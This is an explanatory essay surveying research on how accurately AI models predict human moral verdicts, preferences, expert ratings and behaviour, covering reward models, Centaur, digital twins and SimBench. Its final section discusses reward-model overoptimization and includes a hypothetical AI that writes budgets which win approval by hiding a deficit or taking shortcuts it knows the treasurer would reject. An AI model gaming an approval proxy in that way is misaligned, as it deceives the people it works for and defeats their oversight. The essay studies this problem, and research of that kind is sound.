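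Much more capable models have since replaced all four, so the sizes of these errors are mainly of historical interest. The experiment is still a useful warning that a model can reproduce human ratings of familiar scenarios by recognising the kind of story, and that researchers will notice only if they change the story.

*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) ran the opposite test on newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.7 Max. It reworded moral dilemmas in ways meant to keep the meaning the same, so a consistent model should have kept its answer. Depending on the model, the most common answer was the same across all three wordings in only 50 to 75% of dilemmas. Most of the changes were probably small, because the models still ranked the dilemmas in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.87. Human participants in the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues also sometimes departed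 from their usual answer, even when the wording hadn't changed.

### Agreeing on the verdict but not the reasons

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on 500 short moral cases, such as whether an excuse is reasonable or whether someone deserves what they expect. Three people judged each case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict on 88 to 89% of cases, and two people agreed with each other on 88%.

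The two figures measure slightly different things, because the majority view of three people is more stable than one person's view. It would be better to compare the models with a fourth person who judged the same cases. If the judges are interchangeable, 88% agreement between pairs implies that a fourth would match the majority on between 88 and 93% of cases. The lower figure applies if all the disagreement comes from a few cases that split people evenly, and the higher one if people are equally likely to disagree on every case. The models were therefore about as good as another person, or slightly worse.

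The reasons people and models gave matched less well. When they judged an everyday action wrong, they chose one or more of ten principles to explain why, including harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping and respect. Machidon and colleagues measured overlap as the number of principles both chose, divided by the number either chose. If one person picks harm and respect and another picks harm and truthfulness, the overlap is one third. Overlap averaged 0.420 between two people and 0.350 between a person and a model.

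Models' reasons differed from people's only a little more than people's reasons differed from each other. The 0.350 figure also includes four smaller open models, so it may understate how well the three leading ones did. Those three overlapped with each other at 0.687, which means their reasons were much more uniform than people's.

People and models differed most clearly in cases about duties and excuses. In one, somebody asks a driver, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" The driver says no, because the car is stolen. All three people and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. Across all such cases, people most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), whereas the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

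Reasons matter for prediction because they affect what people will say about the next case. Suppose the treasurer rejects the repair delay because the town promised residents new pipes this year. If residents vote to release the town from its promise, she may change her mind. A model that correctly predicted her rejection but attributed it to the risk of burst pipes would predict that she would reject the draft again. The evidence is limited because all five people in the pool from which Machidon and colleagues drew their judges had a broadly Central European background, and because the reasons that people or models give may not be what produced their verdicts.

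Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, found a similar mismatch in views about motives. People and models read about a doctor who learns of fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper, then rated the doctor's moral character and possible motives on six-point scales. People who read that the doctor reported the fraud rated the doctor's character 1.23 points higher than those who read about silence, and all five models also rated it higher. People's ratings of the doctor's desire to help others were almost the same in both cases (a difference of −0.01 points), whereas the models' ratings were 0.65 to 3.52 points higher when the doctor reported the fraud. People also rated the doctor's hostility towards colleagues 0.66 points higher in that case, but the models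 mostly didn't.

People can apparently think well of a whistleblower and still suspect them of acting on a grudge. The models described the whistleblower more favorably, which would lead to bad predictions about a case where the grudge was obvious.

The study gives another example of a misleading correlation. Llama 3.1 8B's character ratings for the four versions of the story correlated at 0.92 with people's. Yet it rated a doctor who stayed silent almost the same as one who went to the newspaper (4.09 and 4.08), so it missed one of the main contrasts in the story.

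### What changes people's minds

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested whether the same circumstances sway people and models. They took dilemmas in which someone could do good by breaking a moral rule, for example by killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then changed one circumstance at a time by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing the strangers with the reader's family.

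Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. The benefits had the largest effect on most models, but in a survey of 132 people, putting family at risk had the largest effect (12 points), followed by vivid suffering (11) and explicit benefits (8).

Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift as people did. OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, agreed with people on only 35% of the 20 surveyed dilemmas, but its shifts correlated with theirs at 0.52 for explicit benefits and 0.61 for vivid suffering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with people on half of the dilemmas, yet the correlations for its shifts were lower, at 0.40 for explicit benefits and 0.20 for vivid suffering.

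The human sample in this comparison is small. If the 132 people were spread evenly over the four versions of each dilemma, about 33 answered each version. The difference between two groups of that size has a standard error of up to 12 percentage points, as large as the biggest average effect. Even a perfect predictor would have had only a modest correlation with shifts measured this roughly. The study gives good reason to test sensitivity to circumstances separately from verdicts, but it can't show which models predict that sensitivity best.

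Another limitation is that neither study asked models to predict what most people would say. Sauter and Schirmer asked models what they themselves would do, and Machidon and colleagues asked for the models' own verdicts. A model trained to be cautious might say it wouldn't kill the gang leader and still correctly predict that most people would. The results are therefore better evidence of how closely models' judgments resemble people's than of how well models can predict people's answers.

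### Scores from comparisons

Reward models are built to predict preferences. They use the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula that converts the gap between two scores into a probability of preference.

Suppose residents compare draft budgets, and 80 out of 100 prefer A to B. The odds are 4 to 1, so the model sets A's score above B's by ln 4, or about 1.39. If 70 out of 100 prefer B to C, the odds are 7 to 3 and the gap is about 0.85. Adding the gaps puts A above C by 2.23, which corresponds to odds of 28 to 3. The model therefore predicts that 90% of residents would prefer A to C, although nobody has compared them. A reward model computes scores from the text itself, so it can also score a draft that nobody has seen.

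Even if those probabilities are exactly right, a prediction that each resident will prefer A to B is wrong for one in five, so the noise ceiling for that comparison is 80%.

*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the OpenAI project that led to ChatGPT. The people who compared answers for training agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted 72.4% of these people's choices and 69.6% of the choices of people who had supplied no training data.

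The reward models may not have reached the highest possible accuracy, which can exceed the rate at which two people agree. That maximum was about 84% if every comparison divided people to the same degree, but only about 73% if some comparisons split people evenly and the rest were unanimous. Researchers would need many people to judge each comparison to find out which figure is closer to the truth.

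Benchmarks for reward models mostly avoid this problem by using answers whose quality is easier to establish. Most of *RewardBench 2* (2025), by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, tests whether a reward model gives the highest score to the one good answer among four, so guessing is right 25% of the time. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. Many of the bad answers contain a factual mistake, a mathematical error or a breach of an explicit instruction. The benchmark therefore measures whether a reward model favours answers that people *should* prefer, at least by a common standard. Real raters sometimes miss these errors, so a reward model that predicted their ratings perfectly would lose points for missing them too.

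### One person or the average person

A single score for each option can also hide disagreement. Suppose a third of the residents rank three budgets A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can represent this cycle, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three budgets the same score and predicts that each has a 50% chance of being preferred in any comparison. Predicting the majority's choice for each pair would be right 67% of the time, and predicting each resident's choice from their group's ranking would always be right.

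The example shows why an accurate model of the average person may predict a particular person badly, although real preferences are rarely so evenly balanced. Demographic facts help only a little. In Park and colleagues' simulations of American adults, predictions from a demographic profile were little better than always guessing the most common answer, while an interview and earlier survey answers helped much more. Wu and Dreher gave their models simulated respondents who varied in age, gender and student status, and a difference of almost 16 years in age changed the ratings by at most 0.22 points on the six-point scale.

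The alternative is to learn from the person's own ratings. *TIGER* (2026), a system for suggesting research ideas that suit a particular scientist, trains a separate reward model for each researcher. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 ideas for this training. *TIGER* checks whether a reward model has learned one researcher's taste by comparing it with reward models trained on other people's ratings. This comparison is necessary because people share much of their taste. A model could predict the treasurer's ratings quite well just from the fact that everyone dislikes budgets that don't add up.

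### Predicting who will agree with a statement

Some systems use predictions about individuals to find statements that a whole group can accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe one such system, the Habermas Machine, in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*. The Google DeepMind system takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and works as follows:

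1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question.
2. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common view.
3. A reward model predicts, from each person's written opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects a winner.
5. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

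Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. This advantage is modest but real, though it doesn't measure how accurate the predictions in step 3 were, because people could prefer a system that writes well even if it chose poorly among its drafts.

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for choosing a short list of statements that represents people who disagree. To represent 100 people with five statements, the method looks for a statement that some group of 20 would rate highly, assigns it to them, and repeats the search with everyone who is left. A language model predicts the ratings, because no one could ask each person about every possible statement. In a survey about how chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 participants said the five statements represented them "mostly" or "perfectly".

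The method is mathematically guaranteed not to ignore any sufficiently large group with a shared view, provided the AI's predictions are accurate. If the AI misjudged what a minority would accept, the method could leave that group without a statement while appearing to have worked.

Participants rate the statements as soon as they read them, so the AI is predicting what they approve of, although researchers often call this predicting what people "endorse". The Habermas Machine's round of criticism does give people some chance to reconsider.

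### Judging research proposals

Predicting experts' opinions of new ideas is harder than predicting judgments of moral scenarios and chatbot answers, which are mostly quick to read and which ordinary people can judge. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) had people and AI models rank the research proposals addressing each of 20 questions. It measured agreement with the human panel's average ranking by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Individual reviewers averaged 0.57 and the best model, GPT-4.1, averaged 0.42. The reviewers had a slight advantage if the panel's average included their own rankings.

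GPT-4.1 came closer to the human standard when scoring proposals than when ranking them. This can happen when proposals are similar in quality. Suppose the panel gives two proposals 3.4 and 3.6 out of 5, and a model gives them 3.6 and 3.4. Each score is off by only 0.2, but the model ranks the proposals in the wrong order.

Baig, Joren and Benton built a harder test in August 2026 from proposals for AI safety research. It is called *TASTE* but is unrelated to the graphic-design benchmark of the same name. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

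Before discussion, the researchers' preferences between two proposals for the same question matched only 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Some researchers disagreed about whether a technique would work, and others had misread a proposal. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% among preferences that the researchers were strongly confident in. The final benchmark also required the two proposals' scores to differ by at least two points, which left 92 pairs.

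Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would match the benchmark's labels 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched 60%. Because the test used only 92 pairs of proposals, the model's true accuracy could plausibly be from 50 to 70%. The 77% estimate is also approximate, because it usually combines one researcher's score for the first proposal with another's score for the second. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement with the labels was 83%.

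Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. *TASTE* reports that swapping the order of two proposals changed models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the other 74 pairs. If that figure comes from the same runs as its overall 60%, it was right on about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs.

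More thinking helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. Examples of researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. Models often used the examples to look for shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement argued that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. Researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote relatively little and could not search the web. That is a fair criticism if the aim is to identify good proposals, but the models were predicting the opinions these researchers formed, however hastily. Haste does make those opinions noisier, which limits how accurately either people or models can predict them.

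Strong general ability does not seem to be enough to predict what people approve of. On *TASTE*, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. The benchmark is too small to rank the models reliably, since each score could be off by about ten percentage points either way.

### How close to the ceiling?

We can roughly compare these results by measuring how much of the gap between guessing and the human standard each predictor closes. On Machidon and colleagues' moral verdicts, the leading models closed at least nine tenths of the gap between a coin toss and the accuracy of a fourth person. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models closed between two thirds and nearly all of the gap between guessing and the ceiling. GPT-4.1 closed about three quarters of the gap on research proposals in general, and Fable 5 closed a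 little over a third on safety proposals.

An AI could probably predict that the treasurer would reject a budget with a hidden deficit, because nearly everyone would. It would be less reliable at predicting which of two honest repair plans she would choose, or what new fact would change her mind. Experts often disagree about close choices like these, so there may be little expert consensus to predict, and the AI would have to learn what this particular treasurer thinks.

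The results don't show that expert approval is inherently harder to predict than public approval, because the models had different amounts of data. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models learned from tens of thousands of comparisons by the people whose choices they predicted, while the models in the safety test had at most a few examples. Predictions of ability showed a similar contrast. Maia learned weak players' mistakes from records of their games, while general-purpose models often misjudged which exam questions students would find hard. Nobody has collected enough expert judgments of research proposals to find out how much of the remaining gap better data would close.

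## Does skill at one kind of prediction about people carry over to another?

Most of the systems described so far make only one kind of prediction. Maia predicts chess moves, and reward models predict which of two answers people will prefer. Researchers trained each on data about what it predicts, so its success is not evidence that an AI good at modelling people in one respect will be good in others.

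A better test is to score the same system on several kinds of prediction. If training a model on what people do also improves its predictions of what they approve of, that is evidence that the skill carried over. Researchers can also keep the model fixed and change the information it gets about a person. For example, an AI might predict the treasurer's ratings of budgets better after seeing her accounting exam results. Even if a model improves at both kinds of prediction, the skill may not have carried over, because the model may have become more capable in general, including at unrelated tasks such as chemistry.

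### Ten million choices in 160 experiments

Centaur, which did no better than its base model on reworded moral scenarios, is probably the most ambitious attempt at a general predictor of human behaviour. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) turned the records of 160 psychology experiments into text, including the instructions, what each participant saw and which option they picked. They built Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B to predict the 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people made in these experiments. In many of the experiments, people learn by trial and error which of several slot machines pays best. Others test memory or decision-making.

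Binz and colleagues kept back 10% of the participants for testing. They scored each model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to people's actual responses, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama 0.58 and a set of specialised psychological models 0.56. Since e^−0.44 is about 0.64, Centaur typically gave the actual response a probability of 64%. The same conversion gives these figures for experiments outside the training data:

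| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none available |

The new story and the three slot machines are small changes, because the training data included the same task with spaceships in place of magic carpets, and slot-machine tasks with two options and with more than three. Centaur also improved on Llama by about four percentage points in logical reasoning, which is further from anything in the training data. In six other new kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games, Centaur predicted people's choices well, while Llama without the extra training was less consistent.

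All of this is transfer from some behaviour in experiments to other behaviour in experiments. It can't show whether knowing what someone can do helps predict what they approve of, because each participant in the training data appears in only one experiment.

### Is Centaur just finishing stories?

Other researchers soon found tasks where Centaur did badly. One is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must work out a sorting rule that changes without warning. Centaur had not been trained on it. According to *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), a specialised model predicted people's responses better, and when Centaur performed the task itself, it stuck to outdated rules much more than people do.

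The psychologist Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. In one test, described in lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, Centaur could repeat lists of up to 64 items perfectly, whereas most people manage about seven digits. According to the slides, the testers had instructed the model to have a perfect memory, which may explain some of this. If the result holds without that instruction, it is a serious failure to predict what people can do, because Centaur had fitted people's performance well on the shorter lists in its training data.

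Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026), in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality*, make a more basic objection. Centaur receives the beginning of a story about someone taking part in an experiment and predicts how the story continues, rather than taking part itself. On their view, the 160 experiments are a single task with 160 different openings. Their earlier comment, *Not Even Wrong* (2025), called Centaur a model of behaviour "sans cognition". It has no account of how memory or attention works, so the same training could fit data from creatures that remember long lists better than short ones. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, add that other language models came close to Centaur's results on one well-known task after receiving information about how the task worked. They warn against inferring from similar outputs that a model thinks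 as people do.

These are strong objections to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. They matter less if the aim is only to predict people, since an AI that reliably finished stories about the treasurer would predict the treasurer well. But they give a reason to expect Centaur to have trouble with new tasks. A theory that includes a limit on memory implies that the limit will apply in a new task too, whereas Centaur has to extrapolate from the stories it was trained on.

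### Small models and computer code

Another worry was that Centaur might be relying on patterns in people's sequences of choices and ignoring the experiments. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen much smaller models on the same data and then removed parts of the text. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over chance. But they did worse than chance when vague placeholders, such as "a shape", replaced what participants saw and the feedback they received, so the models do use the content of the experiments.

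Model size hardly mattered for predicting responses in experiments used for training. Oh and Gobet found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur on these experiments, provided training could adjust enough of the smaller model. The eight models they compared closely gave people's actual responses typical probabilities of 58 to 60%. On 18 new experiments, the same models ranged from 36 to 45%, and the largest in each family did best. All fourteen models trained on the 10 million choices beat the best model without that training on familiar experiments, but only three did so on new ones. Much of what the models learned from those choices was therefore specific to the training experiments, and success on new ones depended more on what the larger models contained before this training.

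Predicting how well people understand computer code is a more distant test. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) compared Centaur with Llama on nine earlier studies of programmers. Centaur predicted the programmers' responses better in seven, mostly by a small margin, and slightly worse in one.

In some of the studies, programmers had to say what a piece of code would output, which mainly tests ability. In others, they rated how readable the code was, which is closer to approval. Centaur's advantage over Llama was 0.09 and 0.18 standard deviations in the two largest studies of outputs, and 0.23 in the largest study of readability. Training on laboratory behaviour thus helped slightly with both, which is some of the most direct evidence of carry-over. Part of the benefit was probably familiarity with the answer format.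 When Lehmen and colleagues removed the code, the task description and the earlier responses, Centaur's advantage grew sharply, and they suggest that it had simply learned to predict single-character answers.

### The same people's attitudes, personalities and choices

Park and colleagues' simulations of individual Americans allow a cleaner comparison, because one model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the same people's social attitudes, personality traits and choices in economic games. Participants also repeated their answers, so each kind of prediction can be scored on a scale from the accuracy of a guess that ignores the individual to the consistency of the person's own answers.

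| Target | Guess ignoring the individual | Simulation using interview and surveys | Participant two weeks later | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes (accuracy) | 59.3% | 72.8% | 79.5% | 67% |
| Personality (average error, 1–5 scale) | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Games (average error, 0–1 scale) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.21 | None |

The simulations did best on attitudes and worst on behaviour, which counts against the idea that what people do is easier to predict than what they think. Extra information about a person seemed to make predictions of choices in the games less accurate. Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.56 between simulated and real choices when the model had only a demographic profile, and of 0.45 to 0.50 when it had interviews, surveys or both.

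The games measure how generous or trusting people are, so they are evidence about behaviour rather than ability. The comparison also favours predicting attitudes, because the model received information that resembled the attitude questions. Park and colleagues removed overlapping questions, but the interviews still contained the answer to about one attitude question in ten and some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. The model had no comparable record of how each person had played other games for money.

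Even the baseline for the games may be too weak a test of the simulations. Suppose four people in five give away everything and the fifth gives nothing. Guessing the mean of 0.8 for everyone gives an average error of 0.32, while guessing 1 gives only 0.20. Something like this seems to have happened when Park and colleagues trained a smaller model on other participants' choices. Its error fell to 0.24, but it gave nearly everyone the same answer. So a single well-chosen guess would probably have beaten all the individual simulations by more than the table shows.

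### Digital twins

A *digital twin* is a language model that is given one person's answers to many questions and tries to answer new ones as that person would. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset for building digital twins from the answers of 2,058 Americans, who each spent about two and a half hours on questions about personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and other subjects. In an early test, the twins were 72% accurate, which was 88% as accurate as people were at repeating their own answers.

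Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They measured accuracy as one minus the average error, with error taken as a share of the scale. The twins scored 74.8%, and random answers scored 62.9%. The same language model scored 73.4% with no information about the person and 74.6% with only 14 demographic facts, so the hundreds of further answers given to the twins added only 0.2 percentage points.

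The twins told people apart better than demographic facts alone did. The correlation between their answers and their humans' answers was 0.20 on average, compared with 0.15 for demographic facts. Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that predicts 3 for both is off by one point each time. A model that predicts 3 and 5 is also off by one point each time, but it ranks the two people correctly.

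The twins' correlations were higher for outcomes involving cognitive skills, and lower for political questions, positive or negative evaluations, and questions where one answer sounds more respectable. This suggests that ability is easier to predict than approval, the opposite of what the economic games suggest. But the twins had already been given each person's answers to 85 questions testing cognitive ability. The correlations are also raw, so they may differ only because people answered some kinds of question more consistently than others.

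### Why the correlations can't be ranked

Park and colleagues' simulations had a correlation of 0.86 with people's personality scores, while Peng and colleagues' twins averaged 0.20. Peng and colleagues point out that Park's team calculated correlations across questions for each person, whereas their own were across people for each question. The gap therefore doesn't mean that the simulations were four times as good, or that personality is four times as predictable as everything else.

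Suppose the treasurer answers three questions with 7, 4 and 1, and the mayor answers them with 6, 4 and 2. If a model predicts 6.5, 4 and 1.5 for both, its predictions correlate perfectly with each person's answers across the questions. But it predicts no difference between the two people, so its correlation across people is zero by any reasonable convention. Park and colleagues' results contain a milder case. Simulations based on demographic facts had a correlation of 0.73 with people's personality scores, although their average error was no smaller than the error from guessing the sample mean for everyone.

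The highest possible correlation also depends on how consistently people answer. If people's answers to a question have a correlation of only 0.5 with their own answers two weeks later, even perfect predictions of everyone's usual answer would have a correlation of only about √0.5, or 0.71, with the answers they give on one occasion. A correlation of 0.6 would be very good for that question but poor for one that people answer with near-perfect consistency. Comparing targets requires the same kind of correlation for each and a measure of how consistent people are, and few studies provide both.

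### Does general ability help?

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these problems by scoring 45 language models in the same way on 20 datasets. The models predict what share of a group will choose each option. A perfect prediction scores 100, and predicting that every option is equally popular scores about zero. For example, if 80% of people choose A over B, predicting an even split is wrong by 30 percentage points. A model that predicts 70% is wrong by 10, so it removes two-thirds of the error and scores about 67.

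The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Anthropic has released much stronger models since, so the differences between prediction targets are now more informative than the score. Models predicted stated opinions and self-descriptions better than they predicted choices between gambles or responses to moral dilemmas. This agrees with Park and colleagues' results, even though one study tested predictions about groups and the other tested predictions about individuals.

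Models with more general knowledge also tended to predict better. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, but at only 0.48 with scores on a test of competition mathematics. Giving models more time to reason made little difference. The correlation is weak evidence that one skill causes another, because the sample is small and larger models tend to do better at most things. It does suggest that knowing a lot about the world helps in predicting many kinds of human response.

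Centaur scored 8.5, about half the 16.6 scored by a version of Llama that Llama's developers had trained to follow instructions. Centaur's training on human behaviour raised its score above that of Llama without this further training, but general training as an assistant raised the score more. Peng and colleagues similarly found that digital twins built on Centaur did worse than twins built on GPT models.

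However, training a model as an assistant can make it worse at predicting people's answers when they disagree. Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after such training. It raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree, but the benefit shrank as disagreement grew. On a yes-or-no question, training would begin to lower scores once the split was closer than roughly 76 to 24. Hu and colleagues argue that a model first learns to reproduce the variety of things people write, and later training rewards it for settling on one good answer. If 55% of residents support a new water tax, a model that has learned to find the best answer may predict 90%, which gets the majority right but overstates support by 35 points.

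Even when a model is predicting only people's opinions, the same training can make it better at predicting what most people think and worse at predicting how much they disagree.

### People are less rational than models expect

Several of these studies found the same error: predictors expect people to choose more rationally than they do. For example, a predictor might expect people to choose an even chance of $110 over a certain $50, because the gamble is worth $55 on average, but many people take the $50. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared predictions by models including GPT-4o with a large set of real human decisions, and found that the models made this error.

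The same models did much better at a related task, inferring what someone wanted from a choice that person had made. Their inferences closely matched those that people make. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models share people's often mistaken expectation that others will act rationally. A model could learn from people's writing how they judge each other's choices and still mispredict those choices.

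Newer and better-informed models still have some version of the problem. Interviews and surveys reduced seven of the eight distortions that Park and colleagues measured in their simulations, mostly by about half. The exception was excessive rationality in the economic games. Training a model on other people's choices didn't remove that excess and made the simulated players too generous. Peng and colleagues' digital twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly when the people they simulated did not, even though the twins had seen those people's results on cognitive tests. The twins could rank people by cognitive skill to some extent but still overestimated what those people knew, much as language models often underestimate how hard students find exam questions.

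Familiar experiments can hide this. People tend to stick with a preselected option. The twins did the same in a classic test of this effect, probably because its result was in their training data, but they did not in a new test.

Greater capability may even widen the gap between skill at one kind of prediction and skill at another. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave language models experiments that economists had designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models answered more like people on tasks about preferences, but on tasks about beliefs, where there is usually a correct way to reason, they often answered rationally where people go wrong. The models were giving their own answers, not predicting other people's, so asking for predictions might produce better results. But if a model's own answers influence its predictions, as the twins' near-perfect knowledge suggests,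 then greater capability would help it predict what people like while making it more likely to overestimate how well they reason.

### How much carries over?

Comparisons between systems show some carry-over, with GPT-4.1 doing well at predicting ability, approval and behaviour. It was the best language model in two studies of exam difficulty and in the study of research proposals in general. It came close behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SimBench, and it was the best basis for digital twins, ahead of the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The pattern is suggestive, but the studies compared GPT-4.1 with different systems, and singling it out after seeing the results may make the pattern look more consistent than it is.

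Skill at one kind of prediction carries over much too weakly to support the claim that a system good at one kind must be good at another. With the same model and the same people, Park and colleagues' simulations closed two-thirds of the gap for attitudes and none of it for games. Training on behaviour brought small gains on other tasks, and these depended heavily on how closely the new task resembled the old one.

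The usual argument is about predicting ability and values, but no one has directly tested the two together. A good test would be to predict how well each person performs on tasks and which options they approve of, then compare the accuracy of both predictions with how consistently that person performs and answers. Researchers could start with the Twin-2K-500 participants, who have already taken cognitive tests and answered questions about their preferences.

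## What goes wrong when an AI optimises predicted approval?

A predictor can match nearly all of the treasurer's past ratings and still be a bad guide for an AI that writes new budgets. Most of the accuracy figures so far come from predictors that had no influence on what they were predicting. In RLHF, training the language model to score higher changes its answers, so the reward model soon has to score answers unlike those it learned from. Researchers therefore test a reward model's accuracy on fixed comparisons separately from the performance of a model trained on it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) traces this distinction through several earlier evaluations.

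Suppose the town trains an AI to write budgets that score highly on a model of the treasurer's approval. She might dislike the highest-scoring draft because the model overestimated her approval. She might like it only because it makes the deficit hard to see. Or the AI might take a shortcut even though it correctly predicts she would object, because another part of its training rewarded shortcuts. Predicting her ratings more accurately would prevent the first problem but not the other two.

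### Choosing the highest score favours errors

Suppose a draft's score is its true value, meaning the rating the treasurer would really give it, plus an error. The value and the error are independent and follow the same bell curve, centred on zero. If a draft scores 4, its value and its error are equally likely to be the larger part of that total, so its expected value is 2. When value and error have equal variance, a selected draft's true value is on average only half as far above the mean as its score.

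Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If *V* is the true value, with mean μ, *Z* is an error that averages zero, and the score is *S* = *V* + *Z*, then

E[*V* | *S* = *s*] = μ + (*s* − μ) × Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*Z*)).

If the error has three times the variance of the value, only a quarter of a high score is real.

For example, if value and error each have a standard deviation of 1 and the AI picks the highest-scoring of 100 drafts, that draft will score about 3.5 on average but be worth about 1.8. A perfect predictor would have found a draft worth about 2.5. Halving every score would make the predictions accurate on average, but the AI would still pick the same draft.

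This effect wastes some of the AI's effort, but it can't make the result worse than choosing at random. A higher score still means a higher expected value, so searching through more drafts always helps a little.

### When more optimisation makes things worse

Gao and colleagues found that real reward models behave worse than this. Asking people to rate enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and measured how the gold score changed.

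They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. They measured how far each method moved the answers from the original model's by the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. For best-of-*n* it is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gains in gold score fitted these laws:

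Best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Here α measures how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β measures how strongly it then bends downwards. The values differ between the two methods.

In an invented best-of-*n* case with α = 1 and β = 0.2, *R* = *d* − 0.2*d*². The slope is 1 − 0.4*d*, so the gain peaks at 1.25 when *d* = 2.5. It falls back to zero at *d* = 5, and beyond that the chosen answers are worse than the original model's.

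| Answers to choose from | *d* | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.0 | 0 |

With these numbers, best-of-*n* does little harm in practice, because nobody will generate 200 billion answers to one question. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from where it started. It also needs a larger KL divergence to have the same effect, so KL divergence can't be used to compare the amount of optimisation between the two methods.

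Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after the results were known. They attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better in that data, a reward model may learn to give higher scores for length, even where extra length no longer helps.

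Reward models held up better under optimisation when they were larger or trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, they were barely better than chance. The size of the language model being optimised mattered less. Gao and colleagues tried two sizes, and the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both. Evidence from other studies is mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites one in which more capable agents often earned higher proxy rewards and lower true rewards, and another in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion.

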